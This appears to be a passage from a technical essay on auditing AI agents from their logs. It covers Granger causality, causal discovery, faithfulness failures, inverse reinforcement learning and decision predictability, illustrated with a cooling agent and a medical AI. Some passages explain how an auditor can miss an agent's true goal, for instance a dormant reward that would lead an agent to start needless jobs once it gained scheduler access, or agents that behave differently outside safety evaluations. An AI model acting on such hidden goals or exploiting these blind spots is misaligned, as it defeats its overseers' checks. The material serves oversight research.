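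The same calculation can rank a side effect, such as electricity use, well above the target. Suppose an electricity meter records the previous command plus measurement noise with a tenth of the variance of e. A forecast of the meter reading has an error variance of 0.2 without the commands and 0.1 with them. The link from command to electricity use therefore has a strength of ln(2), seven times that of the link to temperature.

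### The same problem in economic policy

Economists met this problem decades ago, because central banks also act to keep certain variables steady. They often call it Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature stays the same. Someone who compared fuel use with indoor temperature would find no correlation and might conclude that the furnace does not heat the house. According to *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (Peston, 1972), Kareken and Solow had made the equivalent point in criticizing Friedman. They argued that if monetary policy were perfectly successful, changes in money would have zero correlation with changes in economic activity.

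Peston worked out the general case for a target Z, such as national output, and an instrument U, such as government spending:

Z(t) = a Z(t−1) + U(t−1) + c e(t−1) + e(t)

The rule that keeps the target Z steadiest is U(t) = −(a + c) Z(t), which leaves Z(t) = e(t). The instrument U then correlates perfectly with the target in the same period, but only because the policymaker's rule sets U from Z. U has no correlation with the target one period later, which is the value it affects. Peston also considered weaker and stronger responses, and concluded that the correlation "throws no light on the effectiveness of policy".

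That claim is slightly too strong for the cooling agent. In the table above, only an agent that under-reacts produces the wrong sign, and it still steadies the temperature. But an auditor could not recognise the wrong sign without already knowing the true one, and the right sign is consistent with both helpful and harmful agents.

Granger's test entered this debate in the 1980s. An abstract for *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* describes models in which money steadies output and yet fails to Granger-cause it. Buiter (1986), in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, gives a short proof. With a single target y and a single instrument x, the model is

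y(t) = a y(t−1) + c x(t) + u(t)
x(t) = g y(t−1) + v(t)

Here g is the policymaker's response and v covers mistakes and changes of mind. Putting the second equation into the first gives

y(t) = (a + cg) y(t−1) + c v(t) + u(t)

Once a forecast includes the last value of y, older values of x add nothing, so x does not Granger-cause y. But x still affects y whenever c is not zero, and the policymaker can change how y behaves by choosing g. If a = 0.9 and c = 1, a response of g = −0.9 removes all the carry-over from one period to the next, and g = −0.45 leaves half of it.

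Granger accepted the logic of an earlier version of Buiter's paper but called its framework "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic". He objected that real policymakers do not fully control their instruments, may know things the public does not, and work with imperfect models and unclear targets. Buiter replied that v can represent imperfect control and shifting objectives, and that the proof still holds.

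The reply depends on timing more than Buiter allowed. In these equations, the instrument x affects y within the same period, so past values of y already reflect past mistakes. If x takes one period to work, past values of y do not yet reflect the latest mistake, so that mistake helps predict the next y, although Buiter says that the result holds for any delay. That is why the cooling agent's random variation produced a Granger link of 0.095. With a delay, the link disappears completely only if the policymaker follows an exact rule. An auditor's choice of time step matters for the same reason. If each row of the log covers more time than an action takes to work, the evidence from random variation can show up only as a correlation within the same step.

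Buiter also criticises a remark in Granger's 1980 paper that only the unpredictable part of a government-controlled interest rate has any policy impact. The cooling agent is a clear counterexample, because the predictable part of its command, 0.9 D(t), removes 81 per cent of the variance in temperature, while the unpredictable part only adds variance. In the next paragraph of that paper, Granger wrote that "controllability is a much deeper property than causality", and Buiter agrees.

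In *Why U.S. Money does not Cause U.S. Output*, Rodríguez and Rowe (2002) studied Hong Kong because American monetary policy affects it without targeting it. Hong Kong ties its currency to the dollar and so in effect imports American policy. If the Federal Reserve acts to steady American output, the remaining fluctuations are its forecast errors, which past policy cannot predict. Past policy can still help predict Hong Kong's output, because the Federal Reserve does not act to steady it.

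The data covered 56 quarters, from 1986 to 1999. In the main tests with the money supply, which included long-run relationships, the past American money supply helped predict Hong Kong's output (p = 0.02 or lower, depending on the specification) but not American output (p = 0.60 or higher). A causal graph based on these results would have an arrow from the American money supply to Hong Kong's output, which was a side effect, but none to American output, which was the target.

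The evidence is suggestive at best. Rodríguez and Rowe advise caution because the tests used seven lags of three series, which is a lot for 56 quarters. The link to Hong Kong disappeared in one two-series version with the federal funds rate. It is also possible that American money predicted Hong Kong's output because the news that prompted the Federal Reserve to act reached Hong Kong by other routes.

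Keating and Smith (2018), in *The Optimal Monetary Instrument and the (Mis)Use of Causality Tests*, avoided the problem of unknown causes by simulating an economy. They fitted a standard model to American data and compared an interest-rate rule with rules that fix the growth of different measures of money. The best rule fixed the growth of the Divisia index, which weights each kind of money by the services it provides. Switching to this rule was worth 0.71 per cent of household consumption, mainly because inflation became steadier.

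In Granger tests on 500 simulated samples of 200 quarters each, the Divisia index was the only candidate that failed to Granger-cause prices, with a median p-value of 0.116. A plain sum of currency and deposits passed easily, although fixing its growth would have left the economy without a unique equilibrium. Predictive power was therefore a poor guide to which instrument would work best.

This failure differs from the thermostat's. The simulated central bank was setting the interest rate, so nobody was using the Divisia index to control prices. The interest rate did Granger-cause both output and prices. Control that only partly succeeds can leave a strong link in the data, so an auditor should not expect every pursued goal to disappear from a graph.

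### Actions that seem to cause what they anticipate

Acting on forecasts can also add false arrows to the inferred causal graph. In Buiter's account, a government may base its decisions on information missing from the analyst's data. In a Granger test, the policy instrument may then appear to have predictive power that comes from the missing variable.

A change to the cooling example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose the agent can read a schedule of upcoming computing jobs, and the log leaves the schedule out. The schedule reveals half of the variance in the next change in load. Call that part s and the rest r, so that e(t) = s(t) + r(t). The agent sends

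A(t) = 0.9 D(t) + s(t+1)

The temperature is then r(t), which nobody could have predicted, so the command does not Granger-cause the temperature. But the command helps predict the next load. A forecast from past loads alone has an error variance of 1, and adding the command cuts the variance to 0.5, which gives a Granger strength of about 0.69. The resulting graph has an arrow from cooling to the heat load, which cooling cannot affect, and none to the temperature, which it does affect. Earlier, an auditor could rule out the heat load as a goal because no path led from the command to it. With this graph, the auditor would rule out the temperature and suspect the agent of controlling the load.

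The schedule is a hidden confounder that affects the command before it affects the load. LPCMCI could mark the link between command and load as undetermined, but ordinary Granger tests and PCMCI would report that the command causes the load. Likewise, if an agent warns users before planned outages and the log omits its maintenance calendar, the warnings would seem to cause the outages.

### Is faithfulness a safe assumption?

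Faithfulness, the assumption that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent, would rule out most of the hidden links above. Its best-known defence, from Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, is that two causal paths cancel only if their strengths match exactly. If the strengths were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exact match would be zero. For the cooling agent, a match requires k to equal exactly 1.

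Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that nature does not draw these values at random. Rational numbers also make up zero percent of the number line, but people encounter them constantly because they don't choose numbers at random. Evolution favours organisms whose internal processes balance. Some sea slugs live in estuaries, where the salinity of the water changes with the tides. They can seal off their soft tissue, and two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells together keep their internal salinity steady. Within the range where these animals live, external and internal salinity are statistically independent, although several causal paths connect them.

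Planning can have the same result. *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) recounts an example from the philosopher Daniel Steel. A city improves its roads, expects drivers to speed, and hires just enough police to prevent any increase in fatal accidents. If the plan works, the better roads have no net effect on deaths. Training an AI agent could have a similar effect, since rewarding a steady temperature pushes k towards 1.

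Andersen adds that a near match causes the same problem as an exact one. A cooling agent with k = 0.97 leaves a correlation of 0.06 between the load and the next temperature, and an auditor would need about 2,000 rows to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Even then, a regression on the command would give a coefficient of +0.03 instead of −1. The probability-zero defence is correct about exact independence, but an auditor with a finite log may still miss the link.

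Weinberger argues that the defence does not apply to most self-regulating systems, because they do not rely on two paths that happen to cancel. His example is the Watt governor, which steadies the speed of a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine again. A brief change in workload affects the engine's speed at the next moment, and the speed at each moment affects the speed at the one after. But once the engine has settled, its speed no longer depends on the early change, and this does not require the strengths of any two paths to match. Kennaway's controller is similar, since its output and controlled variable are uncorrelated in the long run for any positive k.

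Unlike Kennaway, Weinberger thinks these failures do little harm as long as each model matches the time scale of its data. A short-run model should include the moment-to-moment feedback, but a model of the engine after it has settled can leave it out. The arrows may differ between the two models. In the short run, the engine's speed sets the angle of the arms, but in the settled model the angle sets the speed.

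This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants a correct model at one time scale. It helps an auditor less, because the settled model leaves out the agent's effort to hold a variable steady. To see that effort, the auditor needs data from before the system settles, and may not know how quickly it settles. Kennaway agrees that short time scales can reveal links that longer ones hide, but also found zero correlation between output and controlled variable when the disturbance changed ten times faster than the controller could respond.

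*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) describes another way for links to weaken, without a controller. In nonlinear systems, the effect of one variable on another can change sign with the state of the system. In the paper's example, a predator suppresses its prey in one phase of an ecological cycle and has the opposite relationship with it in another. If the system spends similar time in both phases, the average dependence can be close to zero. An agent that opens a vent would produce the same pattern if the outside air were sometimes warmer and sometimes colder than the room and the log omitted the outside temperature.

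The paper concedes that exact independence is rare but argues, correctly, that very weak dependence is just as hard to detect in practice. Even very weak dependence requires the two phases to roughly balance, though, and the paper gives no measurements of how often they do. Its formal theorem covers a separate case, in which the dependence between two variables fades as the time between them grows, so it does not show that a link over a short delay would disappear.

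An auditor may sometimes be able to detect that faithfulness has failed. *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) proves that part of the assumption is testable, because some failures leave a pattern that no faithful graph could produce. Other failures fit a wrong graph perfectly, including that of the full-strength cooling agent with random variation. A heavy load predicts more heat at the next step but also prompts more cooling, and the two effects cancel exactly. The load is therefore independent of the next temperature, even though the command depends on the load and the next temperature depends on the command. The first stage of PCMCI would drop the load as a possible cause of the temperature. Without time stamps, the data would fit a graph in which the load and the temperature both affect the command but not each other.

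Time stamps help here because the command comes before the temperature, so the temperature cannot have caused it. An auditor who knew that the log included every common cause could reject the wrong graph and conclude that faithfulness had failed. Without that knowledge, the auditor could explain the log equally well by supposing that a hidden variable affects both the command and the next temperature, and that the command has no effect on the temperature.

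## What behaviour determines about an agent's reward function

Causal discovery leaves the agent's goal out of the graph. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the agent has a goal and pursues it more or less competently. Successful control is less of a problem for IRL, because an agent rewarded for a steady temperature should produce one. But IRL needs more assumptions, and even when they all hold, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

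### The problem and its inputs

IRL usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the probabilities of the next state s' depend only on s and a. A reward function f(s, a) scores each action in each state. Later rewards are discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The task is to find f from the agent's policy π(a|s), the probability that it takes action a in state s.

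The analyst also needs the environment dynamics, the discount rate and a behavioural model, which is a rule for how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that the analyst can estimate the policy and the dynamics from a long log by counting. The estimated probability that the agent chooses action a in state s is the share of visits to s on which it chose a. The estimated probability that s' follows is the share of those choices of a after which s' came next. This works if the log records the whole state and the agent eventually tries every action in every state. The discount rate and the behavioural model are not in the log, so the analyst has to assume them.

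Most IRL research uses one of three behavioural models. An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest value. A Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes takes worse actions, but the lower an action's value, the less likely the agent is to take it. A maximum-causal-entropy agent randomises in the same way, but accounts for its own future randomising when it plans.

Optimal behaviour reveals very little about an agent's reward function. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any log of behaviour. An agent that randomises reveals more, because how often it takes each action shows how strongly it prefers one to another.

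### Many rewards for one policy

Cao and colleagues use the maximum-causal-entropy model, which has three equations:

Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]
π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a)/λ ) / Σ exp( Q(s,b)/λ )
V(s) = λ log Σ exp( Q(s,b)/λ )

Q is the value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it is expected to lead to. The sums run over all available actions b, and a larger λ makes the agent more random. Taking the logarithm of the second equation gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the first equation for Q and rearranging gives

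f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')]

We can get π and the probabilities of s' from the log, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v can take V's place. If we build a reward f from any v, then f(s,a) + γE[v(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing by λ, exponentiating and summing over actions gives exp(v(s)/λ), because the action probabilities add up to one. So v satisfies the third equation, which has only one solution when γ is below 1, and an agent with this reward would follow exactly the logged policy.

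Counting unknowns also shows that the policy leaves one free number per state in the reward function. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to one.

Consider a room that is either normal or hot. If the agent turns a fan on, the room is normal at the next step, and if it leaves the fan off, the room is hot. In both states the agent turns the fan on 80 per cent of the time. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and set v to 0 for the hot room. Setting v for the normal room to 0, 2.77 or 5.55 gives three rewards:

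| State and action | Reward A (v = 0) | Reward B (v = 2.77) | Reward C (v = 5.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, fan on | −0.22 | 1.16 | 2.55 |
| Normal, fan off | −1.61 | 1.16 | 3.94 |
| Hot, fan on | −0.22 | −1.61 | −3.00 |
| Hot, fan off | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

Reward A is higher when the fan is running, whatever the temperature. Reward B depends only on the temperature and is higher when the room is at a normal temperature. Reward C includes a penalty for running the fan, but the reward for a normal temperature is large enough that the agent runs it anyway. All three produce the same 80 per cent, so nobody could tell which of them the agent has, even from an endless log.

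IRL algorithms still return a single reward because they add a rule for choosing among the candidates. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell's original rule chose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Such a rule provides no evidence about the agent. An auditor could instead assume that the agent's reward depends only on states, not on its actions. In the fan example, this leaves only reward B, up to an added constant, but the assumption is itself a claim about the agent's goal.

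### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same. They let the reward R(s, a, s') depend on the next state as well. One such change is potential shaping:

R2(s,a,s') = R1(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the state. The agent receives a bonus for entering a state and a deduction at the next step, and the two cancel after discounting. Rewards A, B and C differ only by potential shaping.

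Another change, S'-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a backup cooler switches on at one of two racks, each with probability one half. A reward of 10 for cooling rack 1 and 0 for rack 2 has the same average as 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. An agent would use the cooler equally often under all three reward functions, although they represent quite different goals.

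Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy agent determines its reward function up to these two changes. If the analyst sees only the agent's trajectories, the rewards of transitions that can never occur are also undetermined. An optimal agent's policy leaves much more undetermined, because any reward function that makes the same actions best will fit.

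Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Rewards A, B and C would all work for training a second agent to act optimally in the same room, because the best policy under each is to keep the fan on. But an auditor who wants to know the target variable needs to distinguish A from B.

Which reward is true also matters if the dynamics change. Suppose an engineer rewires the backup cooler so that it always cools rack 1. Using it is then worth 10, 0 or 5, depending on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, the learned reward can give an action any expected value. The result relies on rewards that depend on the next state, since S'-redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

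### The same reward in two environments

A change in the dynamics can also help the analyst tell the rewards apart. Suppose the engineer disconnects the fan, and the agent knows that the room will be hot at the next step whatever it does. Its choice no longer affects the future, so only the immediate reward matters. The agent still turns the fan on 80 per cent of the time with reward A, but 50 per cent with reward B, which gives it no preference, and 20 per cent with reward C.

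The analyst can now work out the missing values. In this example,

v(normal) − v(hot) = 2 × ( 1.39 − log-odds of "fan on" after the change )

where 1.39 is the log-odds before the change. If the agent turns the disconnected fan on half the time, the log-odds are 0 and the difference is 2.77, which is reward B.

Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent's reward function can be recovered from its behaviour in two environments if the environments are different enough. Each environment gives an expression for the same reward, and setting the two expressions equal produces one linear equation for every state and action. The environments are "value-distinguishing" if these equations determine at least one of the two value functions up to a constant. The reward is then also known up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

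Observing an agent under two different discount rates can have the same effect, because an agent that cares less about the future reveals more about its immediate rewards. An auditor can rarely change how an agent discounts, so a known deadline may be more practical. On the last step of a task the future no longer matters, so rewards A, B and C again lead to different choices. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour at different distances from a deadline identifies a reward that doesn't change over time. The auditor must know the terminal reward and see many episodes, and the available actions must lead to sufficiently varied paths through the states.

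All of these results assume that the agent acts well in each environment. If an agent learned to use the fan while it worked and kept switching it on out of habit, the analyst would see 80 per cent in both environments and wrongly conclude that the agent has reward A. Cao and colleagues also warn that if the two environments are barely different enough, small errors in the estimated policy or dynamics can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

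### Variables the agent cannot influence

The condition in Cao and colleagues' theorem is hard to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a test that a computer can run. The analyst builds a matrix from the two environments' dynamics and discount rates, with one column for each state in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is one less than its number of columns. The fan example has four columns and rank three, so it passes. In a simulated grid of 100 squares, two environments that differed only in how often moves went astray also passed, and the researchers recovered the reward up to a constant.

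They also prove that no number of environments can identify the reward if the state includes a variable that changes on its own, unaffected by the agent's actions or the rest of the state. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. The heat load in the cooling example is such a variable. If we add 100 points to the reward whenever the load is high, the agent collects them at the same moments whatever it does, so the bonus doesn't change its behaviour in any environment.

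The extra points are harmless only while the agent cannot affect the load. If someone later gave the agent access to the job scheduler, an agent with this reward would have a reason to start unnecessary jobs, and the auditor would have found no warning of this in the earlier logs.

An analyst may be able to predict an agent's behaviour without identifying its reward function. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid in which a randomly changing wind pushes the agent about. The reward they recovered from four environments with different wind patterns was not the true one, but it produced the optimal policy under new wind patterns. In a model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), they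 could identify it exactly. This depends on the analyst choosing the right quantities beforehand.

If the log omits the load, which it has included so far, the load becomes a hidden confounder, and the half-strength agent's cooling seems to raise the temperature. An analyst who mistook this pattern for the room's dynamics would read every strong cooling command as an attempt to heat the room. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for studying travel behaviour, warns more generally that when states are missing, the learned reward can absorb the agent's beliefs and constraints. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because it is closed would seem to dislike bridges if the data didn't record the closure.

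### Letting the experimenter choose the environments

An analyst who can choose the agent's environments can pick ones that differ in useful ways. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is that adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes only its zero point or scale, and no experiment can determine either. The scale can't be determined because they assume an optimal agent, whose choices don't depend on it. The rest of the ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments.

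In the first case, an experimenter can set the dynamics freely, and the reward depends only on the state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or move to the other state in its pair. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. Each experiment tests all pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure can find the worst state.

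The experimenter then offers the agent a choice in each remaining state between staying there and accepting a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the reward of that state on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter finds this value by repeatedly halving the range of α. For 1,000 states, the experimenter needs ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others to within a hundredth of that scale.

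This is consistent with Rolland and colleagues' negative result, because an experimenter with this much power leaves no variable outside the agent's influence. A real auditor has less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Their algorithm chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and settings they tried.

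The simulated agent solved every maze optimally and knew where the walls were. These may be the hardest conditions to ensure for a trained AI agent. The agent described earlier still ran competently to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin, but an auditor who assumed it was optimising its training reward would have misread the test.

### The cooling agent's two goals

IRL cannot tell whether the cooling agent protects rack 1 or the average of both racks. Suppose one candidate reward is minus the square of rack 1's next temperature, and the other is minus the square of the average temperature. For a load D and a command A, the expected reward under the first is

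−(0.9 D − A)² − Var(e)

The two racks always have the same temperature in the log, so the second reward gives the same expression. The command does not affect later loads or any temperature after the next one. Under both rewards, an optimal agent therefore sends exactly 0.9 D, and an agent that randomises sends commands that are normally distributed with mean 0.9 D and variance λ/2.

Cao and colleagues' proof covers a finite number of states and actions, but temperatures and commands are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous cases, where behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes on events with probability zero. The two goals disagree only when rack temperatures are unequal, which has probability zero in the cooling log.

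A second environment helps distinguish the two goals only if it makes the racks' temperatures differ. If an engineer doubled the load on both racks, or halved the strength of the cooling, the temperatures would remain equal and both goals would still fit the agent's behaviour. Doubling the load on rack 2 alone would make them differ. An agent that sees the change and adapts would still send 0.9 D if its goal were to protect rack 1, but 1.35 D if its goal were to protect the average.

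The log also isn't enough to determine how strong the agent's preferences are. Multiplying both the reward and λ by ten leaves the policy unchanged, so the spread of the commands determines only the ratio of reward to λ. An agent with strong preferences and a high λ can therefore behave the same as one with weak preferences and a low λ.

### Goals and irrationality

All of these results assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent as a reward R paired with a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The analyst sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

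Without assumptions about how the agent plans, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner always maps that reward to that policy. The cooling agent may be good at keeping the room at the desired temperature. Or it may be rewarded for overheating the room but plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would earn reward. In general, if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do the opposite reward and a planner that minimises where p maximises. Observing the agent in new environments does not help, because both pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment.

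Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by measuring the simplicity of a planner and reward function, taken as a pair, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program. Some of the simplest pairs are useless as explanations, such as a planner that ignores the reward and always follows the observed policy, or a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for anything else. They also argue that a reasonable account of a human's goals would be more complex than these pairs, since it would have to specify the size of every bias.

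The last argument is a conjecture about people and is weaker for a simple artificial agent. A short program could describe the cooling agent's actual goal and planner, but a program describing the reversed pair would be almost as short, so the auditor could not choose between the pairs on simplicity alone.

Another reply is that the choice may not matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that follows up the paper, compares two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, and a physicist can use either. Similarly, an auditor who only wants to predict the cooling agent could use either pair. But the choice matters if somebody gives the inferred reward to a competent agent, which would then overheat the room.

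Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. The paper calls these "normative assumptions" and suggests looking for the smallest sufficient set. For a trained AI agent, one candidate is that training selected for competence at something, which makes a planner that always fails unlikely. This assumption is reasonable, but it comes from knowing how developers made the agent, not from the agent's log.

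### When the model of rationality is wrong

The behavioural model an analyst assumes may be only roughly right. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares the three standard models. The optimality model is very fragile, the Boltzmann model tolerates at least moderate errors, and the maximum-causal-entropy model lies in between. None tolerates a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics.

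*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. Misjudging the agent's randomness does no harm, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. But even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate or dynamics can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one.

This can happen with potential shaping. Suppose we add 1,000 points to reward B for each arrival in a normal room and subtract 2,000 for each step that begins in one. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the later loss is discounted to 1,000 points on arrival and cancels the gain, so the agent behaves as before. With γ = 0.51, the loss would outweigh the gain by 20 points and the agent would avoid normal rooms. If this modified reward were the true one, an analyst who wrongly assumed γ = 0.51 would reject it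 as incompatible with the log.

This reward is contrived, and the theorem covers the worst case. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance might avoid the problem, but the analyst would have to be sure that the true reward isn't among them. They also suggest combining IRL with other data, and using algorithms designed to tolerate inaccurate dynamics.

A policy estimated from a finite log is never exact, which adds another source of error. The same paper proves that very similar policies can come from very different rewards, even under the Boltzmann model. This happens when the agent has almost no preference. An agent that turns the fan on 50.1 per cent of the time may want the opposite of one that does so 49.9 per cent of the time, and a short log is not enough to distinguish them. A small error in the policy matters less when the agent has a clear preference.

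An analyst can also assume the wrong form of discounting. People often seem to discount hyperbolically, for example by giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+t). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (+30). Going home is worth 0. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so an agent that reconsiders goes home.

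An analyst who assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that buying memberships costs the agent nothing, or that the agent enjoys buying them. Skalse and Abate prove that for agents with non-exponential discounting, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about the reward to find the optimal policy for that reward.

### IRL and causal discovery compared

The table compares what the two approaches assume when an auditor has only a log.

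| Assumption | Causal discovery | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| The log includes every common cause of actions and outcomes | Yes, except for LPCMCI | Yes, if the analyst estimates the dynamics from the log |
| Faithfulness | Yes for PCMCI and LPCMCI | No |
| The analyst knows the environment dynamics | No | Yes, or can estimate them |
| The analyst knows the discount rate and how the agent turns rewards into actions | No | Yes |
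| Stability over time | The same mechanisms at every step | The same dynamics, reward and planner at every step |

An auditor could use causal discovery to estimate the dynamics and then pass them to IRL. But any false or missing arrow would affect the inferred reward, and Skalse and Abate's results suggest that the effect could be large. For example, if the full-strength cooling agent never randomises, the log contains only one command for each load, so counting cannot show what any other command would have done. If an engineer already knows how the cooling works, the auditor can use that knowledge in IRL instead of estimating the dynamics from the log.

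## What past behaviour determines about actions under new conditions

An agent's actions under new conditions depend on its beliefs as well as its utility, so an auditor who knew exactly which utility it maximises would still need to account for those beliefs. Bellot and colleagues work out how much an observer can predict in this situation. Past behaviour can sometimes rule out an action in advance, but often it cannot.

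### An agent that acts on its own model

Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that sees a context C, such as a patient's test results, and makes a decision. A utility Y between 0 and 1 follows. The agent behaves as if it had a structural causal model of its surroundings and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. They make no claim about the agent's internals, and the model may differ from how the world works.

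The observer has unlimited data on contexts, decisions, utilities and any other recorded variables, but cannot see the model. To link the data to the model, Bellot and colleagues assume "grounding", meaning that the agent's beliefs about the effects of each decision match the real effects in the training environment. If a treatment cures 60 per cent of patients there, the agent believes that it cures 60 per cent. They consider this assumption reasonable for an agent trained there by reinforcement learning.

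With grounding, the observer can work out the agent's best decision in the training environment directly from the data. But grounding does not cover what the agent believes would happen if somebody changed that environment.

### Two models that fit the same patients

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1, and Y = 1 means the patient gets well. Blood pressure, Z, is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, but the record does not show each patient's type. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table gives two models that the AI might have.

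| Patient type | Z without the second drug | What works without it | What works with it, first model | What works with it, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 1 |
| B | 0 | Only treatment 1 | Neither | Only treatment 0 |
| C | 0 | Only treatment 0 | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 0 |
| D | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| E | 0 | Neither | Only treatment 1 | Only treatment 0 |

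Both models fit the existing data perfectly. Without the second drug, treatment 0 works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment 1 for 60 per cent. The models also agree about types A and D, whose blood pressure was already 1, but disagree about the other three types, whom nobody has observed with Z = 1.

In the first model, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 works for 20 per cent. In the second model, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 works for 80 per cent. The AI's choice depends on which model it has, and more data of the same kind would not reveal which one that is.

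This example illustrates the general rule that observational data alone do not settle what would happen under an intervention. Bellot and colleagues trace this rule to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The observer in the example knows the effects of both treatments, which is as good as having run an experiment on treatment, but has not run one on blood pressure. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that two agents that behave identically in a safety evaluation may behave differently outside it.

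### When an observer can rule out a decision

Past behaviour can rule out some decisions under new conditions even when it does not determine which one the agent will make. Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap between two decisions, a and b, as the expected utility of a minus that of b in the agent's model under the new conditions. The observer finds the smallest gap among all models that fit the data. If it is above zero, a is better than b in every such model, so the agent will not choose b.

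An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

Theorem 1 in the paper covers changes that fix a variable Z at a value z. Write P_a for probabilities in the training environment when the agent makes decision a, and E_a for averages. The agent is weakly predictable in context c if and only if L(a) > H(b) for some pair of decisions, where

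L(a) = E_a[Y | c,z] P_a(c,z) / ( P_a(c,z) + 1 − P_a(z) )
H(b) = ( E_b[Y | c,z] P_b(c,z) + 1 − P_b(z) ) / ( P_b(c,z) + 1 − P_b(z) )

L(a) is the lowest utility the agent could expect from a after the change, and H(b) is the highest it could expect from b. P(c,z) is how often the context and the value z occur together, and E[Y | c,z] is the average utility when they do. The term 1 − P(z) is the share of cases in which Z had some other value. The data do not show what would have happened in those cases with Z = z, so L(a) gives them a utility of 0 and H(b) gives them a utility of 1.

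The medical AI has no context to consider, so both denominators equal 1. Patients with Z = 1 make up 0.4 of the total. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. At worst, treatment 1 works for nobody else, so its overall success rate is 0.4. At best, treatment 0 works for everybody else, so its rate is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, as in the second model. The same calculation for treatment 0 gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

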